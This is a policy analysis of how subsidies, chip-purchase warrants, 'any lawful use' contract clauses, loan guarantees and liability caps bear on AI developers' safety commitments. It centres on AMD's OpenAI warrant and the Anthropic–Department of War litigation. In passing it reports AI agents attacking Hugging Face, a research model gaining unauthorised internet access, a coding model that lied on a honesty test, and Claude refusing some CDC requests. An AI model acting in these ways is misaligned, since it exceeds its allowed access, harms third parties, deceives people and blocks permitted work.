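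Several small payments may depend on the same event. If three funders each offer $50 million for meeting the same launch date, each might calculate that its own offer adds only $20 million to the expected cost of honest testing, but together the offers add $60 million. Losing one source of funding can also trigger the loss of another, for example if a bank can recall its loan when the developer loses a grant.

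Whether a pause endangers public support can also depend on a project's size. A $10 billion data centre meets the $200 million minimum for Texas's sales-tax exemption after spending 2 percent of its budget, so a later pause in construction would not endanger the exemption. A $210 million site could cut only $10 million before falling below the minimum, and it could lose the exemption if it paused near the end of the five-year investment period.

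### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

In October 2025 the chip maker AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice it filed with the US securities regulator, OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, in tranches that vest (become available to OpenAI) as it buys AMD's processors. The contract describes the warrant as an incentive for OpenAI to make "substantial purchases", and the two companies agree to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes.

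The first tranche vests when AMD has delivered enough of its MI450 processors to draw one gigawatt of electricity. OpenAI has already committed to buying this first gigawatt. For the full award to vest, OpenAI, its affiliates or approved third parties must buy six gigawatts, and AMD's share price must reach targets that rise to $600 for the final tranche. OpenAI loses the right to buy any shares it has not qualified for by 5 October 2030.

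The filing refers to delivery and purchase of the processors, whereas OpenAI's announcement tied the first tranche to the first gigawatt of "deployment", which sounds as if the processors must be in use. OpenAI could take delivery of the processors while holding back a model, so on the published terms a four-month launch delay would forfeit none of the shares.

A safety pause could cost OpenAI $16 billion if it led the company to buy five gigawatts by October 2030 instead of six. This estimate assumes that AMD's shares reach $600, which would make the whole award worth $96 billion, and that every gigawatt earns the same number of shares, about 27 million. If AMD's shares never reached $600, OpenAI would not receive the final tranche with or without a pause.

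The shares could be worth more than the processors. Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge* puts a similar AMD deal with Meta at up to $60 billion over five years. If that covers six gigawatts and OpenAI pays similar prices, a gigawatt costs about $10 billion. At $600 a share, OpenAI would then have a reason to buy the last gigawatt even with no immediate use for it. The warrant rewards OpenAI for adding computing power, which it could use for safety research, customers or the next large training run.

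These conclusions are provisional because AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and the conditions OpenAI must meet to claim vested shares. Either could contain earlier deadlines or a requirement to put the processors to use. OpenAI also loses any shares it has not yet qualified to buy if AMD ends the supply agreement "for cause". AMD's filing does not include the purchase agreement, which would show whether cancelled orders count as a cause. If they do, a long pause could make OpenAI lose several tranches at once.

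Scott (2026), in *AMD (NASDAQ*, valued the OpenAI award at roughly $72.6 billion in late November 2026, or about $454 a share, well below the $600 that the final tranche requires. Press accounts are a poor substitute for the filing. Business Standard states that Meta's warrant has no share-price targets, but AMD's February 2026 filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, includes targets that also rise to $600.

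As with the data-centre tax exemptions, whether the warrant counts as support depends on which other buyers the developer is compared with. Meta received the same number of shares for the same volume of purchases, and Business Standard lists similar arrangements between Cerebras and OpenAI, Marvell and Google, and Qualcomm and Amazon. The discount may therefore be the market price for a very large customer, but a small developer that buys a few thousand processors gets no warrant.

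### Whether the terms matter next to commercial pressure

A sceptic could accept these sums but think them too small to matter. Anthropic spent about $61 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so a $150 million tranche would cover about two and a half days. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 investors were seeking about $35 billion of debt to build more than a gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic to lease. It argues that such long leases make slowing down harder. Leases on market terms belong in both sums.

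Developers can also break commitments when no subsidy is involved. xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, Gallagher reports, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher blames competition for such failures.

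The size of a payment matters most when the decision is close. Suppose in the worked case that launching after a failed test would cost the developer $250 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A delay costs $200 million without the tranche and $350 million with it, so the developer does better to wait if there is no tranche and to launch if there is one. The tranche reverses the decision whenever the expected damage from launching is between $200 million and $350 million.

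For a company that loses $5 billion from a delay, the same tranche matters only if the expected damage is between $5 billion and $5.15 billion. The objection is therefore largely right about small grants to the biggest developers, but it is weaker for smaller companies and for awards as large as AMD's. Legal penalties also do little to offset a large payment. California's law on safety frameworks caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

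In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down despite the cost. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

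OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

These cases show that developers sometimes delay despite commercial pressure, so how much they would lose by delaying can still influence the decision. But OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to pause in August. Its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and going ahead without better controls could have led to further attacks and legal claims. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is better evidence of voluntary restraint because no safety incident prompted it.

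OpenAI held the AMD warrant during both of its pauses. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, a little over 1 percent of the five years OpenAI has to qualify for the shares, so on the published terms the warrant gave it little reason to keep training. A payment that depended on meeting a fixed deadline in August or September would have been a harder test. To learn from the pauses how much such deadlines matter, an analyst would need to know which payments, if any, depended on work that OpenAI or Anthropic had planned for those weeks.

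## Contracts that require a developer to drop its limits on use

Some contracts require the developer to give up a commitment, whereas a payment deadline makes one more expensive to keep. These contracts usually do this through an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer use a system for anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Most of the facts below come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes nearly all of them as undisputed.

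### How the dispute began

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system itself selects a target and launches the strike.

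In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. The talks failed, so the concession may never have taken effect. It still shows that Anthropic changed its position in response to the demand, which an analyst who recorded only the public refusal would miss.

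On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's business partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it, and the court later held this inconsistency against the government.

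Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The exclusion and the first injunction

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth formally excluded the company on 3 March by designating it a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, the latter part of a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

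Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. It blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the § 3252 designation, but left the department free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The ruling left the § 4713 designation in force while the other designation was blocked.

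### Why the two courts reached different results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department, two to one, on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws. Both laws' definitions of supply chain risk begin with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, but they differ in two other places.

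| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| How the list of acts ends | "or otherwise subvert" | "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

The California court held that § 3252 covers covert acts, and that openly taking a position in contract talks is not one. It also found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government dropped its claim to the contrary. The only remaining ground was the department's distrust of Anthropic, which the court held was not enough.

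The D.C. Circuit held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating its design. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but it read the law as depending on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other law, so both courts could be right on this point.

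They also disagreed about why the department acted, and that disagreement is harder to reconcile. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. The two bans had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, and the department threatened a designation only after the dispute reached the press. In a memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's speech and the exclusion. It reasoned that the department had tolerated years of advocacy for AI safety and acted only when Anthropic refused a contract term, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

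The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin also had to judge the president's order and the ban on contractors, both announced in openly hostile posts. But Mondaq notes that the two cases rest on the same operative facts and record, so the courts read some of the same evidence differently.

In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The D.C. Circuit counted such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could obstruct government work. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In a separate incident, an Anthropic executive talking with one of the department's software suppliers questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit concluded that this dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform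 as needed. Lin found no evidence of what the executive's concern was, and noted that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection.

The courts also differed on whether the department should have warned Anthropic first. Lin thought a warning would have let Anthropic correct the department's mistaken belief that the company could switch off a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit treated the lack of notice as harmless. It held that training alone creates the risk, and if so, the correction would not have changed the result.

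### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. For example, a rule against bringing "knives, guns or other objects" into a courtroom doesn't cover a sandwich. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith.

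Lawyers have given examples of how broadly the ruling could apply. National Law Review suggests that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company could too, if it won't send staff to a war zone without protection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

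The law lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier only after finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slower review of each system that used Claude. If later courts do the same, this requirement will rarely protect a supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also argues that the department skipped required procedures and that the court ignored plain evidence of retaliation. On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek,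 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such requests are generally unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance than most.

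The exclusion still stands, though it is narrower than the ban Hegseth announced in February. It covers work for the department but not the rest of the government. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer gives them written instructions to do so. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) noted on 19 October that the department had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. Some contractors may drop Claude entirely anyway, because it is hard to separate defence work from shared office software.

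### The case for letting the government decide

The department argues first from democratic control. It says that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do within the law, and that a company that bans a lawful use puts its own judgement in place of theirs. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

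The second argument is that soldiers need equipment that works. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Even rare refusals could matter. Suppose a model refuses 12 of 10,000 realistic test requests and an operation involves 500 such requests. If refusals are independent, the chance of at least one during the operation is about 45 percent.

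The department also feared having to ask permission. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban. A commander can't reasonably wait for a company's answer. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that government lawyers also said AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would physical hardware.

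An "any lawful use" clause does little to address the concern about refusals, though the concern is valid. The two bans were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see directly how the department used Claude. Deleting them would not change how Anthropic had trained the model, so Claude would be as likely to refuse a request as before. Thorough tests and a right to a corrected model would better protect a buyer worried about refusals. The argument from democratic control doesn't have this weakness, because it is about who may set the rules, whether or not the model follows them.

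### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it believed Claude could not yet carry it out reliably and a mistake could be grave. For its ban on surveillance, it argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

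The weapons ban rests on a judgment about how reliable the model is, which its developer is well placed to make. An engine maker that certifies an engine for ten hours of flight isn't overruling the air force's decision to fly for twelve. Amodei made a similar point in a January email to Michael, saying that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail. Claims about reliability can be tested, and a ban based on unreliability should end once the system proves reliable enough.

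Surveillance is a harder case because it raises a political question as well as the technical one of whether Claude collects too much. The political question is whether the law protects privacy well enough, and an AI company has no special authority to answer it. Anthropic can still decline to help, as any company can with work it objects to. It repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so its position didn't require the department to go without AI for these uses.

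Both positions are compatible with ending the contract. The California court called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". In her March ruling, Lin wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department replied that ordinary termination would not stop its contractors from using Claude in their products. Lin noted that Michael never gave this reason in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors.

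The clause and the exclusion should therefore be judged separately. A developer that refuses to drop its limits loses one contract if the government simply buys elsewhere, but it stands to lose far more business if the government also threatens its other customers.

### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the department hours after the government punished Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence of what the contract allows, because he was a competitor who had just lost the department's business and had reason to be harsh.

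Hegseth's January order covers all of the department's contracts for AI services, so new agreements with OpenAI, Google or xAI should contain the same clause. The clause alone does not show what each company gave up, because the surrounding wording can change its effect. The versions of the clause below are invented.

| Wording | What limit it leaves |
|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Only the law, so a new law or legal opinion can widen the permitted uses |
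| "Any use lawful on the date of signature" | The law as it stood then, including any gaps |
| "Any lawful use; the developer keeps its safety filters" | Whatever the filters block, for as long as the developer controls them |
| "Any lawful use except mass surveillance of Americans" | A ban that holds if the contract defines "mass" and someone can detect a breach |

The same comparison works for amendments. If a developer announces that it has strengthened its terms by adding a promise to obey surveillance law, the contract still permits the same uses as before, whereas an amendment that forbids a particular lawful use does narrow them. The analyst should compare the full, dated text of each version, because either side may describe an amendment as stronger or weaker than it is.

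The D.C. Circuit lists a brief supporting Anthropic's position from some employees of OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. A board weighing a similar clause should expect some of its own staff to object.

Rivals' terms also affect what a refusal achieves. If another developer supplies an equally capable model for the banned use, the first developer keeps its promise by refusing but may not prevent the harm. When a developer refuses because its model is too unreliable for the use, the refusal does more good if rival systems are equally unreliable and the buyer takes the warning seriously.

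### Setting the clause beside each restriction

A contracting officer or company board can start by writing the use clause next to each of the developer's restrictions and looking for a use that the clause permits and the restriction forbids. If they can't find one, the conflict is only in the wording. The comparison for Anthropic's two bans would look like this.

| Restriction | Use that falls in the gap | Possible settlement |
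|---|---|---|
| No lethal autonomous warfare | A strike without human approval, if the law allows it | Keep the model away from weapon controls until it passes agreed trials |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Profiles of millions of people built from purchased data, if the law allows it | Agree on a number of people above which a court or independent reviewer must approve the search |

The officer should next ask whether the buyer wants the use in the gap. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either banned purpose. A buyer in that position loses no planned use by accepting the bans for a two-year contract. It may still object on principle, or want the banned uses available in case of war, but the officer should record that as the reason and not claim an immediate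 need.

The board should also record where each limit operates. Anthropic places limits in its contracts, in the model's training and, for ordinary customers, in filters that can intervene during use. Signing an "any lawful use" clause removes only the contractual limit. If the model then refuses a lawful request because of its training, the buyer may accuse the developer of breaking the contract. The developer should disclose known refusals before it signs, and the buyer should test for them.

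### Who decides a disputed case

Even a precise restriction will produce doubtful cases. Suppose the contract bans searches that cover more than 100,000 Americans, and an agency runs ten searches of 20,000 people each. The agency considers each search permitted, but the developer considers all ten a single banned search of 200,000 people. The contract should specify who resolves such disputes, how quickly, and whether the disputed use continues in the meantime.

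The last point, whether the use continues during a dispute, often matters most. If it continues, a ban on autonomous strikes offers little protection, because nobody can reverse a strike. If it must stop, the military could lose a tool in the middle of an operation, which is what the department said it feared. For weapons, the safest answer is not to connect the model to the controls, which settles the question before deployment. A surveillance search can usually wait a day for a decision, except in emergencies, which the agency must report afterwards.

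The contract should also name who may raise a concern and which official receives it. Anthropic's executive spoke to a software supplier, and the department later cited that conversation as a reason for distrust. A question sent to a named official would have been harder to mistake for a threat to withdraw the model.

### The price of refusal

Refusing a contract's terms can cost a developer far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the potential loss was at least 20 times the contract's yearly value.

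More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Anthropic made the estimate of billions while seeking relief in court. The estimate assumes that all the measures stayed in force, but the injunction blocked the broadest of them. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical of the damage to Anthropic's reputation and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin gave little weight to Anthropic's revenue growth after March because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

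A board can estimate its exposure by multiplying each possible loss by its probability. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| What refusal puts at risk | Loss if it happens | Chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract itself | $100 million | 100% | $100 million |
| Work for other agencies | $150 million | 40% | $60 million |
| Customers with defence contracts | $2 billion | 20% | $400 million |
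| Legal costs | $20 million | 50% | $10 million |
| Total | | | $570 million |

Suppose accepting the clause would cost the company $300 million in lost staff, lost customers and possible lawsuits. If refusing cost only the contract, the company would do better to refuse. If the threat to its other business raised the expected loss from refusing to $570 million, it would do better to accept, even though the contract and the restriction would be the same.

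This comparison assumes that accepting would remove the threat, which may be wrong. The government told the California court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures simply by accepting the department's terms on 27 February. A board should therefore count only the losses that acceptance would prevent. If half of the $470 million in wider losses would remain after the company signed, refusing would cost $335 million more than accepting, and the decision would be close.

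The contracting officer should also consider the consequences of a developer's refusal. The department allowed six months to replace Claude, and The Week reported in March that the military was still using it in the war with Iran. Later, a supplier that has seen how Anthropic was treated may decide not to disclose that its own system is unreliable for a particular use, leaving the department to discover the fault itself.

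## Guarantees, liability limits and government shareholdings

Guarantees and liability limits reduce what a developer loses if it breaks a safety commitment and something goes wrong. The developer can still lose a great deal by refusing a contract that conflicts with its commitments. A government that buys shares in a developer has a conflict of interest if it must also decide whether the company can release a model, because it gains or loses money with the company.

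### How sharing a loss changes the decision

Suppose a safety test finds a fault in a model, and the developer considers launching anyway. There is a 60 percent chance that the fault does no damage and the launch earns $100 million, and a 40 percent chance that the fault leads to losses of $200 million. The table shows the average results, in millions of dollars.

| | Company bears all losses | Public bears half the losses |
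|---|---|---|
| Company's expected gain | 60 | 60 |
| Company's expected loss | 80 | 40 |
| Result for the company | −20 | +20 |
| Result for the public | 0 | −40 |
| Total | −20 | −20 |

A company that bears all the losses is better off not launching. If the public bears more than a quarter of them, the company profits on average from launching, even though the launch still destroys an average of $20 million in total value. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

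The $200 million might consist of $120 million that lenders cannot recover and $80 million of harm to a hospital whose computers the model damaged. Lenders charge a higher interest rate to cover the risk of default, so the company pays for their expected losses in advance. A loan guarantee removes some of that cost, but the hospital can still sue. A cap on damages limits only the hospital's claim and does not protect the lenders.

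If the government guarantees half of the lenders' loss, the company's side stands to lose $60 million less. Capping the hospital's claim at $20 million has the same effect. Either measure alone makes the launch worth $4 million to the company on average. Taxpayers pay for the guarantee, while the hospital pays for the cap unless the state compensates it.

A guarantee can also make a safety commitment easier to keep. If a four-month delay carries a 10 percent risk of a default that would cost the owners $1 billion, the delay has an expected cost of $100 million on top of lost sales. A guarantee that persuades the bank to wait removes that $100 million cost. An analyst should therefore work out how the guarantee affects both delaying and launching too early.

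### OpenAI's "backstop" and the bailout debate

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing plans. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had muddied her point. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model developers and that if one failed, others would replace it. Altman said OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

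Sacks's argument works for a company that fails through its own mistakes. It is weaker if several fail at once because demand for AI is lower than the level they borrowed to meet. *"We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself"*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that a draft resolution in the House of Representatives warns of such a collapse and puts AI companies' debts in the trillions of dollars. Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, who are leading the effort, want Congress to refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies or lenders that face collapse because of stress in the AI market, and to help the people harmed instead.

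The resolution would not bind anyone, and its sponsors had not introduced it by 28 October 2026. Even if lawmakers vote against a rescue, they can soon reverse their decision. The House rejected a $700 billion bank rescue on 29 September 2008 and passed a revised version four days later.

On 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell more than 12 percent after Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was examining possible accounting problems at the company, and Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading the day before, fell more than 20 percent, according to Common Dreams. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called on lawmakers to rule out any public rescue. But a fall in its share price does not by itself make a company unable to pay its debts, so these losses are weak evidence that either company would need a rescue.

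Some critics think a covert rescue has already begun. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They count the 2026 permitting bill as covert, and say that the securities regulator effectively exempted some data-centre debt from important requirements that summer. Looser rules can make borrowing cheaper and encourage more of it, but they do not pay lenders after a default, so an analyst should list them separately from guarantees.

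### Whether lenders already expect a rescue

An implicit guarantee is a belief that the government would rescue a company even though no law requires it to. Lenders can hold that belief despite official denials. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the American mortgage companies, told investors that the government did not guarantee their debt. Investors lent to them at low interest rates anyway, and in September 2008 the government took control of both and supported them with public money.

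A developer's borrowing rate gives better evidence of whether lenders expect a government rescue. Suppose a developer borrows at 6 percent while companies with similar finances, but no strategic importance, pay 7 percent. On $5 billion of debt, the developer saves $50 million a year. An expected rescue could explain the lower rate, but so could a long lease with a rich customer that makes the developer's income safer. Credit-rating agencies deal with the same problem for banks by publishing one assessment of the bank's own strength and another that includes likely government help. Similar ratings for AI developers would show how much help the agencies expect.

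Price changes after political news can help distinguish between these explanations. If lenders took Friar's remark as a sign of a future guarantee, interest rates on OpenAI-related debt should have fallen after it and risen again after Sacks's denial. A lease with a rich customer would not produce that pattern. The analyst would need to compare the debt with that of other technology companies on the same days, since general market news could also affect rates.

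Lenders' internal credit papers would be even stronger evidence if they list government help as a reason to approve a loan. Share prices are less useful, because a rescue can repay lenders in full while shareholders lose almost everything. For the same reason, an expected rescue may do little to make managers reckless if they own many shares and would lose their jobs. But expecting a rescue can still weaken safety by giving lenders less reason to ask how the company controls its risks.

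### What the White House recommended in November 2026

Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that in October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety. The president's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they had to report and resolve security incidents or face unspecified consequences. On 12 November the task force told federal agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents.

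The text of 12 November is a recommendation. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, it urges agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. It also recommends clearer reporting rules with less duplication, and more protection for critical infrastructure operators, such as power companies, from punitive action by regulators. A recommendation to agencies cannot stop a victim from suing a developer for damages, so Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer overstate its effect when they call it a "rule" that protects AI developers from damages.

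News reports differ on who would receive liability relief. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) relies on an unnamed official's account of the meeting and describes an offer to AI developers. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed, and quotes the text itself in support. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports an official statement that also concerns infrastructure operators that disclose attacks.

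In October, US security agencies distinguished cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, from "control incidents", in which an AI system causes the trouble by taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident and OpenAI had a control incident. The relief would cover Hugging Face on Geller's account, and might also cover OpenAI on Eastland's.

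There is a good case for relief that rewards reporting. CNA notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Suppose a developer faces a $10 million penalty if it reports an incident, and a $30 million penalty if it stays silent and is discovered. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, staying silent costs $7.5 million on average, which is less than the penalty for reporting.

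Waiving the entire penalty for companies that report incidents would remove the financial reason to hide them, but the penalty would no longer give companies a reason to prevent incidents. Reducing the penalty to $5 million for companies that report would encourage both reporting and prevention, because reporting would cost less than not reporting and companies would still have to pay for an incident.

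Other proposals would protect developers more directly. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws and to shield developers from state penalties when other people use their models unlawfully. States could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws, so developers would not have full immunity (Mondaq, *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, 2026). The White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects to a separate proposal by some senators to limit both liability and state enforcement for major technology firms (*Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*).

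Shielding AI developers from penalties when others use their models unlawfully would conflict with any commitment to block dangerous requests, because a developer with weak filters would no longer risk those penalties.

### What a cap did in the nuclear industry

Congress has limited the liability of nuclear operators since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers then offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor. The government promised up to $500 million more and capped total claims at $560 million.

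Congress later replaced the government's promise with a fund that the industry pays for. An operator now buys $500 million of private insurance for each large site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large American reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although the act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

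The cap on reactor operators' liability is a subsidy because operators would otherwise have to insure themselves against larger accidents or bear the risk. Economists disagree widely about its value. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at $21.7 million a year for each reactor under the rules then in force. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) recalculated that figure as $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated $600,000. The highest estimate is 36 times the lowest, mainly because nobody sells insurance against the worst accidents, so there is no market price to use. Anyone valuing a cap for AI developers would have even less evidence, because insurers have decades of data on reactors but no comparable record for AI.

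The cap's effect on safety is also in dispute. In 1977 a federal court in North Carolina struck down the cap, partly because it thought the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, reasoning that the cap left the strict licensing process intact and that a utility would itself suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island fits the argument about losses. Insurers paid about $71 million to people outside the plant, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

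Neither of the Supreme Court's reasons applies easily to AI. A reactor needs a licence before it can run, whereas the October guidance on control incidents is voluntary. And an AI system that attacks a hospital may leave its developer's data centres undamaged, so the developer doesn't risk its property the way a utility does.

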